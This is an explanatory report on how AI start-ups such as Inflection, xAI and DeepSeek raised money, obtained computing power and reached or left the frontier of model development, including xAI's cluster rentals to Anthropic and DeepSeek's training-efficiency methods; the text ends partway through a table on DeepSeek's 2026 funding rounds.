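Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion in June 2026, according to Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026). After K3 came out, it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, after initially seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. By October it was worth around $50 billion, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives higher valuations for its rivals DeepSeek ($74 billion) and Z.ai ($66 billion), and reports that demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity.

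Moonshot's main shortage may be chips rather than money. A White House official has accused the company of training K3 on restricted chips. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would put their makers outside the six-month limit again.

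### Inflection and the licence-and-hire deal

Inflection is the only company in the table that has given up frontier development altogether. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022, and it raised $225 million that year. In June 2023 it raised another $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users. On 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which the company said reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the 70 or so staff followed.

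Microsoft made a licence-and-hire deal with Inflection rather than buying it. In such a deal, a large company offers jobs to a start-up's founders and the researchers it wants, but doesn't buy the start-up's shares. It pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its models, so that the new employees can keep using their earlier work, and sometimes for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders and carries on with its remaining staff.

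Because the start-up's ownership doesn't change, the companies usually don't have to notify competition authorities in advance, as they would for a takeover. Authorities may still review the deal. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, then cleared it because it saw no realistic threat to competition.

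Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million was for the promise not to sue. Press reports also said Inflection's early investors would get back 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times, and that both groups would keep their shares. The fee can't have covered all of that, because paying 1.5 times the early $225 million and 1.1 times the later $1.3 billion would take almost $1.8 billion. Inflection may have had a lot of unspent cash, or the multiples may have applied only to some investors. Microsoft was also an investor, and part of the $1.3 billion reportedly came as cloud credits instead of cash.

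The fee was about 43% of everything Inflection had raised. Microsoft was paying for the team and know-how that Inflection's spending had produced, so the deal recovered part of what would normally be a sunk cost. Investors who expect such a buyer risk less by backing a new lab. But large companies may stop making these deals if they no longer need researchers, and each deal removes a competitor.

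Inflection did not have enough money for the next generation of computing clusters. Sean White, Suleyman's successor as chief executive, said in November 2024 that the company would not compete with firms building systems of 100,000 chips. Such a cluster cost more than three times what Inflection had raised in total. Its chatbot, Pi, was free, so users brought in little money to help pay for one.

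### Adept and Character.AI

Adept, which built AI agents to operate office software, raised about $415 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and about two-thirds of its staff, and licensed its technology for a reported $330 million. Its investors got back roughly what they had put in. Adept explained that it would otherwise have had to devote much of its attention to raising funds for its own models instead of building its product.

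Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, had raised only $193 million when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the company in August 2024. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with around 30 of the 130 staff. The deal paid out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion in the 2023 funding round. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, said that training frontier models had become far too expensive for even a large start-up. Good open-weight models were also available by then, and the company switched to those.

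Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, more than two years after it stopped developing frontier models. The bankruptcy is weak evidence about the returns from building large models, because the investors of 2023 had already taken out their money and the business that failed was a consumer service.

The company that had raised the least received the largest payment, and the one that had raised the most recovered the smallest share of its funds. Buyers seem to value a few people more than a trained model, which would leave a lab that spends its money on chips with less to sell when it exits. But three deals aren't enough to establish a rule, and Character.AI was unusual because Google was paying largely for Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

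### Companies that stopped training large models

Other companies gave up developing large models without losing their founders to a bigger company. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023, when German politicians hoped for a national competitor to OpenAI. Much of the funding was research grants and purchase commitments from customers, and only a minority was equity investment. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, concluded that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself. The company turned to software that helps firms and governments use AI models, including other developers' models. In April 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses.

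Andrulis was describing a shortage of customers. Aleph Alpha had buyers who wanted a European supplier, but too few of them wanted its model when better models were available.

01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing in March 2023, was worth $1 billion within eight months. It had no immediate shortage of chips, because Lee had bought a stock meant to last about 18 months. In January 2025 the company moved much of its pre-training team to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee said that only the largest companies could afford to keep training the biggest models, and that 01.AI would make smaller, cheaper ones. Two months later it was selling business services built on the models of DeepSeek, a rival whose free model had made training one's own look like a waste of money.

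Baichuan, another Beijing start-up founded in 2023, narrowed its aims without leaving. It shifted its focus to medicine in 2025, but Gul still counted it in November 2026 among the Chinese firms with their own family of models.

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI attributed their departures to a lack of money, and Aleph Alpha blamed a lack of customers. None of them cited a lack of good researchers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google evidently thought the staff were worth paying for. These explanations deserve some suspicion, because it's less embarrassing for a chief executive to say that training costs too much than that the model wasn't good enough. Shortages of money and customers are also hard to separate, because a lab with many paying customers can usually find investors.

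### What a list of known companies misses

Of the eleven companies that made an attempt, only Inflection has left. The rate is low partly because the definition of an attempt excludes Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI, which each raised much less than $1 billion. Including those four raises the share that left from one in eleven to one in three, or five of fifteen companies.

This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only by those who survived it. A lab often raises its first billion dollars only after it has lasted a year or two and released something good, so one that spent $300 million and closed in 2024 would never have reached that point. Barriers to entry mattered most to the groups of researchers who looked for money and found none, but nobody can say how many there were, because they may have had no product, staff or press coverage.

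The list also misses successes, especially in China. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Gul reports that within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the top three there. Popularity on OpenRouter is a poor measure of capability, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it that way. But both companies became serious developers without appearing in a list of AI start-ups and their funding rounds.

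Six of the fourteen companies in the table were founded in 2024 or later, and some have had very little time to reach the frontier. DeepSeek took 18 months from its founding, xAI about 23, and Moonshot about 37. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab have all had longer than DeepSeek took, though Thinking Machines Lab has had slightly less time than xAI took. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are about a year old. Discovery Loop is four months old, and even at DeepSeek's pace it would not reach the frontier before February 2028.

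## How did xAI reach the frontier, and why does it now rent out its computers?

xAI raised about $12 billion in its first two years, put most of what it spent into one cluster of chips in Memphis, and released a model near the frontier in February 2025. Fifteen months later it began renting that cluster to Anthropic, one of the incumbents it had set out to beat. Its history shows how far money can take a newcomer, and how much of the money a newcomer might get back.

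### Who paid for xAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped found OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them researchers from leading labs. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November. The company then raised money in five steps.

| Date | New money | Running total | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $135 million | $0.1 billion | – |
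| May 2024 | $6 billion | $6.1 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | $12.1 billion | about $50 billion |
| July 2025 | $5 billion in shares, $5 billion in debt | $22.1 billion | – |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | $42.1 billion | about $230 billion |

In May 2024 xAI had no large cluster of its own, and its models were behind GPT-4. Investors were mostly betting on Musk. Inflection already had a popular chatbot, but in total it had raised only a quarter as much as xAI.

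Musk's other companies helped too. SpaceX reportedly put $2 billion into the July 2025 round, and Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest. In March 2025 xAI bought Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. X supplies Grok with about 350 million posts a day, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Buying X also let xAI offer Grok to the network's hundreds of millions of existing users.

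Nvidia sold xAI its chips and also bought shares in the company. In January 2026 it backed a $5.4 billion fund that bought chips and leased them to xAI. This supplier financing lets a lab use hardware before it has the cash to pay for it.

Borrowing was expensive, even for Musk. Some of xAI's notes paid 12.5% interest, more than twice the rate on most of Anthropic's Broadcom-backed debt.

### Colossus

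xAI trained its early models on chips rented from Oracle. Talks about a much larger Oracle cluster ended in July 2024, and Musk said xAI had to build its own if it was going to catch up quickly. It chose a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis and called the cluster Colossus. SpaceX says the first part came online in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is a little unfair, since the two-year figure is for an empty site and xAI started with a building. Even so, no incumbent had put together a cluster of this size so fast.

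Building in 122 days helped xAI a lot because, on Epoch AI's trend, the cost of a frontier training run rises by only about 50% in that time, compared with about twelvefold during a two-year build.

Colossus started with 100,000 H100s and had about 200,000 chips by early 2025. SpaceX says it has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and buys through individual purchase orders, so xAI had no guaranteed supply. But Musk also ran Tesla, another large buyer, and CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of H100s reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on.

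Power was a harder problem than the building. The factory's grid connection could supply only about 8 megawatts at first, but 100,000 H100s and their cooling need around 150. The regional utility did not approve that much until November 2024, months after training had begun. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines brought in on trailers. It also installed large Tesla batteries to absorb the swings in power demand that occur when thousands of chips pause together to exchange results.

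xAI ran the turbines before it had air permits for them. The company treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, disagreed. In July 2025, after xAI had trained and released Grok 3, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Waiting for it would have delayed the start by about a year, so much of the company's speed depended on a disputed reading of the rules. Another newcomer might not be allowed to do the same, or might not want to try.

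### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025, about 23 months after xAI was founded, probably took the company to the frontier. Grok 4 followed on 9 July, at 28 months, and had a good claim to first place. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on its index of the time, against 70 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI gave it a smaller lead. The lead lasted less than a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

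SpaceX makes the bolder claim that Grok reached frontier-level scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers have reported. The evidence is a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. xAI could also hire people who already knew which methods work, something the incumbents had spent years finding out.

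xAI had raised $12.1 billion when Grok 3 came out, and had used roughly $8 billion in capital by then, not counting buildings and power equipment. The $8 billion combines estimates for hardware and research. Epoch AI valued the hardware in Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025. SpaceX reports that research and development costs in what is now its AI segment rose by $990 million, or 531.5%, in 2024, which implies a total of about $1.2 billion for that year. That total is a little high for xAI alone because it includes X's costs.

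xAI spent most of that $8 billion on things it still owned after the training run ended. A lab that rents its chips would spend only a minority of its money on things it could keep.

### Why xAI joined SpaceX

xAI kept building after Grok 4. Its computing capacity, measured by the power its chips are designed to draw, went from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and about 1 gigawatt in March 2026, according to the first version of the share-sale document, which SpaceX filed on 20 May. Spending rose with it.

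| SpaceX's AI segment (xAI and X) | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | – | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capital spending | – | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

Before depreciation and stock-based pay, the segment lost $0.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Including capital spending, it needed about $8.3 billion in cash that quarter. At that rate, the $20 billion xAI raised in January would have lasted about seven months.

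Revenue wasn't going to cover the difference. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the segment's revenue of $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone had earned in the quarter before Musk bought it. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's features by March, but presumably few paid much for them.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. One SpaceX segment, nearly all of it the satellite internet business Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and lenders trusted SpaceX more than they trusted xAI. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion at 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above a market benchmark rate and used the money to pay off the debts of xAI and X, including the 12.5% notes. SpaceX then expected its June share sale to raise about $74 billion, more than xAI had raised in its history.

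Few would-be entrants have a profitable sister company to buy them. The price is also weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid, since Musk controlled both companies.

xAI was losing people at the same time. Six of the twelve founders had gone by mid-February 2026, and researchers who worked on pre-training left as well. Musk said in March that xAI hadn't been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. In April SpaceX made a deal with Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI. SpaceX would supply computing power, Cursor would contribute staff and data, and SpaceX got the right to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. It has since signed an agreement to go through with the purchase. The price is well above the $42 billion that xAI raised in its three years as a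 separate company.

### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first computing agreements in May 2026. These covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus and its newer sister site, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared SpaceX's account with Anthropic's in its filing of 26 October, after the two companies had amended the deal.

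| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run to the end | $44 billion to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because one agreement could end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expects all the capacity to be available in December 2026. That leaves six months until the end of May, so Anthropic is firmly committed to less than $19 billion over that period.

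Google has also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $920 million a month. At full rates, the two contracts would bring in about $48 billion a year, fifteen times what the AI segment earned in 2025.

The computing contracts immediately raised the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which reached $2.56 billion in the second quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes $1.6 billion of that to the contracts. In the third quarter, the segment's revenue was $7.56 billion. SpaceX said one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of the company's total revenue that quarter, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, a rival lab provided about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

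### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX says it rents out computers for flexibility, since it can use its capacity for its own models or rent some of it out, and can take it back if needed. It says it has enough left to train its own models and serve its users, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, had asked for their agreement to be short.

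Bloomberg gave a less flattering explanation in June. It reported that SpaceX had trouble using the original Memphis site for Grok, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The site had ageing network equipment and several generations of chips, and SpaceX ran into delays in linking it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists the chips as H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s.

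Mixing chip types makes training harder. In a large run, each chip processes its share of the data, and then all the chips combine their results before starting the next step. If the shares are equal, the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish. Engineers can give slow chips less work, but balancing the load across hundreds of thousands of chips is hard. Distance adds delay, because a signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through optical fibre, and a run may exchange results many times a second. Serving customers is much easier to divide up, because each request needs only a small group of chips, which can all be of the same type and in the same building. A site that is awkward for training Grok could therefore work well for running Claude.

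But technical trouble at Colossus 1 can't explain the whole deal. When Anthropic announced it, the deal covered about 220,000 chips, all at that site. By June it covered 325,000, and the additional 105,000 or so were presumably at Colossus II, where the chips are new and uniform. SpaceX chose to rent those out even though they were suitable for training.

In a May filing, SpaceX said the deal would earn money from "unused compute capacity", but it removed the word "unused" in its June amendment. SpaceX was about to sell shares on the strength of its AI business and may not have wanted investors to ask why it had so many idle chips.

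SpaceX still kept a lot of computing capacity. A gigawatt can power about 400,000 of the newer chips, so 105,000 of them would draw about 260 megawatts. Colossus 1 draws a little over 300 megawatts, so the June contracts covered somewhat more than half of SpaceX's gigawatt. The remainder was more than xAI's total capacity in March 2025, four months before Grok 4. The October terms cover much more capacity, but SpaceX has also been building more.

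### Did money buy a lasting place?

xAI clearly bought its way to the frontier. The comparison of Grok 4's training compute with GPT-5's suggests that xAI made up for its lower efficiency by buying more chips, and this worked for a short time.

It is less clear whether xAI has stayed at the frontier. SpaceX made cuts in its AI business in November 2026, and Musk has reportedly said that it is falling behind. His remark carries some weight because he usually makes large claims for Grok, but it is second-hand and weaker evidence than a benchmark score. The departures and the revenue also suggest that xAI has slipped. By the third quarter, SpaceX was earning far more from renting computers to Anthropic than from Grok.

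SpaceX is still spending heavily on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that $15.8 billion of its capital spending in the second quarter went to AI, ten times what it earned from renting out computers in that quarter. This suggests that SpaceX isn't giving up on AI, but the money could be going mainly into computers to rent out, since the figures don't separate chips for Grok from chips for customers.

The first reading, that money bought xAI entry but not a lasting place, is plausible but unproven. There is stronger evidence that by 2026 xAI had chips it wasn't using and was short of experienced researchers and paying customers. The Cursor deal looks like an attempt to buy some of both. Those shortages affect the whole industry, but xAI ran into them despite having more computing power than almost any other newcomer could hope for.

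### How much of the cost was sunk?

The rental contracts are the best evidence so far of what a frontier cluster is worth to a lab that doesn't need all of it. Including buildings, the chips at Colossus 1 cost around $51,000 each, based on estimates for early 2025, and newer ones cost $70,000 to $110,000. At those prices, the 325,000 chips in the June contracts cost roughly $19 billion to $23 billion. Rent of $1.25 billion a month would cover that in 15 to 18 months, before electricity and other running costs.

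SpaceX's AI segment spent about $20 billion on capital projects between January 2025 and March 2026, while its capacity grew by 0.7 gigawatts, which works out to about $29 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* uses a construction cost from an early draft that is nearly eleven times lower, $2.7 million per megawatt, and so concludes that SpaceX would recover its AI investment in a far shorter time, under a month. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which cost much more than the building, because it is only about a quarter of the usual cost of a data-centre building.

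If each newer chip counts as two and a half H100s, Anthropic was paying about $3.50 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, more than the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for 2024 and 2025. Rents had risen even though the chips were getting older, because there weren't enough of them.

This supports the second reading, that much of xAI's entry cost was never sunk. SpaceX made a similar argument on 1 June, according to Cape Fear Advisors, when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". The Commission had asked why SpaceX wasn't publishing the Anthropic contracts. Companies have to publish contracts their business depends on, so SpaceX had a reason to say Anthropic could be replaced.

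Two days later, in a list of risks for investors, SpaceX warned that in an industry downturn it might "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Both statements can be true, since the answer to the regulator assumed that the chip shortage would last. Anthropic is firmly committed only until spring 2027, and if demand fell enough to make it leave, other possible tenants would probably be affected too.

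Rent can't recover everything, either. The AI segment lost $10.4 billion between the start of 2024 and March 2026, and only part of that was depreciation on chips that it now rents out. Even with the first rentals, the segment lost another $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. xAI could recover as much as it did only because it owned its cluster. A lab that had rented the same chips could have sublet them only if its contract allowed it.

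A strong rental market makes entry less risky for a newcomer that can afford to build, but it also makes staying at the frontier more expensive. Using those 325,000 chips for a nine-week training run would have meant giving up about $2.6 billion in rent from Anthropic, so a new Grok would have to earn at least that much more to be worth training.

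## How did DeepSeek and other Chinese companies come close with less computing power?

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 chips, about 1% of the number in xAI's Colossus in early 2025. Yet R1 was only about four months behind the frontier when it came out. Efficient training methods explain much of how DeepSeek came so close. Its parent company also owned a lot of chips, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of copying from OpenAI's models. Since then the Chinese companies have needed far more money, and a US rule of November 2026 threatens their access to the computing power they rent abroad.

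### A hedge fund with its own cluster

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to choose its trades, in the mid-2010s. Around 2021 the fund built a large computing cluster on a reported budget of 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. In a 2024 paper, its engineers described a system of roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. They said it performed nearly as well as Nvidia's own design at half the cost.

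High-Flyer bought these chips before October 2022, when the United States banned sales of the A100 to China. A Chinese company that started later could not legally import one. When Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023, it could use the fund's chips and profits. The ban was a barrier in Stigler's sense for later Chinese companies, because they faced a cost that DeepSeek had avoided. DeepSeek also took no outside investment until 2026, so it had no investors asking for a product.

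V3 ran on a newer chip, the H800, which Nvidia designed to sell in China under the 2022 rules. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The United States banned sales of the H800 too in October 2023, but Chinese companies could keep using the ones they already had.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's costs comes from its own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

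| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The pre-training figure is easy to check. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, which gives 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in 54 days, each chip had to work at about a third of its normal peak speed, which is typical of a well-run job. There is no sign in these numbers that DeepSeek hid a larger run.

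The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. The run cost a little over $3 million by the method Cottier and colleagues use for companies that own their chips, at a price of $30,000 a chip. That is about a twelfth of GPT-4's $40 million.

DeepSeek says its total covers only the official training of V3. The total excludes earlier research and the test runs used to choose the model's design, training methods and data. It also excludes wages and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million. V3 learned some of its reasoning in post-training from a model in the R1 series, whose own development presumably isn't included in the 5,000 hours counted for post-training.

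Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are much higher but much less certain. In January 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. If the chip estimate is right, V3's final run used less than 1% of those chips' computing capacity for a year. But DeepSeek has never published a count, and the fund and DeepSeek's customers would have used some of the chips.

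Denain and Wu found that final runs used 10% to 23% of research computing at other labs, which gives a lower estimate. At those shares, a year of DeepSeek's research computing would have cost $24 million to $56 million. This is probably too low, because DeepSeek also trained other models that year. Even so, it is at least four times the famous figure, and a newcomer that raised $6 million based on DeepSeek's report could not have repeated the result.

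### How V3 and R1 saved computing power

The largest saving came from a design called mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every weight helps to process every token. Most of V3's layers each have 256 small networks, called experts, plus a shared one that handles every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts, and the model runs the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, about one-eighteenth, for each token.

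Training cost depends mainly on how many weights a model uses per token, so a mixture-of-experts model can store a lot of knowledge without using all of its weights at every step. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on a similar amount of text, uses eleven times as many weights per token as V3. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Meta trained it on about eight times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

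However, routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens learns more, so the router picks it even more often, and the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts run but not how much their outputs count, so it interferes less with what the model learns.

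The experts are on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, which is slow on the H800. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled each chip to send data for one batch while it processes another. They report that this avoided nearly all of the delay.

V3 also needs less memory to generate text. A model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid processing them again. A model of V3's size would normally store 32,768 of these numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and uses these in place of the full keys and values, which takes about one fifty-seventh of the space. Compression does little to reduce the cost of pre-training, but it makes long answers much cheaper to generate, both for customers and in later training.

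A third saving came from using less precise numbers. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for V3 with 8-bit ones, which take half the memory and can be multiplied about twice as fast on the same chip. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not make values in other blocks round to zero. It also added up the results at higher precision. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

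R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek's version goes as follows. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for example by checking a sum. Each answer then gets an advantage of

(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each right answer +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Older methods use another large model to predict how well each answer should do. DeepSeek uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't have to train that model.

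DeepSeek later reported in the journal *Nature* that this stage cost only $294,000, again at $2 an hour. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

### Can efficiency make up for ten times less computing?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether labs that spend so much less can still compete, based on whether a method helps poorer labs more than richer ones. A method that both can use does not narrow the tenfold gap.

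A lab with few chips can still invent better methods than its rivals, as DeepSeek did with its compressed memory and its form of reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips also gives a lab good reason to try risky ideas. But labs need computing power to test ideas, and some improvements work better in larger runs. Richer labs also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The transformer, the study of how performance grows with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. So Epoch AI thinks that inventing better methods may even favour the labs with more chips.

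Copying an idea is quicker than developing it. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs had reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Chinese labs also copy each other, because they publish so much. Moonshot used DeepSeek's compressed memory in Kimi K2, and DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a training method that Moonshot had shown works on large models. But American labs can read the same papers. Turning a copied idea into a model also takes months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Zhipu and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for their own research.

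Epoch AI thinks distillation is the only route that favours followers, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. Its best guess, based on patchy evidence, is that distillation reduces the computing power needed several times over. The research model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. Results also depend on the size of the model being trained. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, the one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they were trained for and badly elsewhere, and a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

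Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the whole difference, and that computing power matters most in determining who competes at the frontier. Similarly, in the earlier cost example, the follower spends a tenth as much as the leader on its final run and stays a year behind. If distillation cut the cost of matching a model to a third, the same money would keep the follower only about six months behind. The better Chinese models of 2025 and early 2026 mostly trailed by four to eight months.

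Moonshot has since done better, with a lag of only two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's claim, because Moonshot may no longer have had a tenfold disadvantage in computing power after its fundraising that summer. The real test of the claim would be a Chinese lab taking the lead, which hasn't happened yet.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal method that leading labs use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects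 to rivals distilling Claude without permission.

Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4 billion it used to train the small models on R1's answers. The alleged exchanges could therefore explain a good deal of MiniMax's progress but little of DeepSeek's.

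OpenAI separately told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. DeepSeek addressed part of this when *Nature* published the R1 paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers' comparisons of the models' word choices suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. This is weak evidence, because models can also pick up each other's word choices from the web.

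The accusations have since spread to more companies. In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, among others, of misusing their own users' data for distillation. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (Caixin, 2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that similar charges by US officials had no basis in fact or in law.

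Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies and benefit from restrictions on them, which is reason for some caution about their counts. But there is now a little evidence from the Chinese side. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is correct, Zhipu was relying on distillation, though one anonymous source can't establish how much.

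### What it now costs to stay in the race

DeepSeek relied on its parent's money for nearly three years and then raised about $23 billion in five months.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
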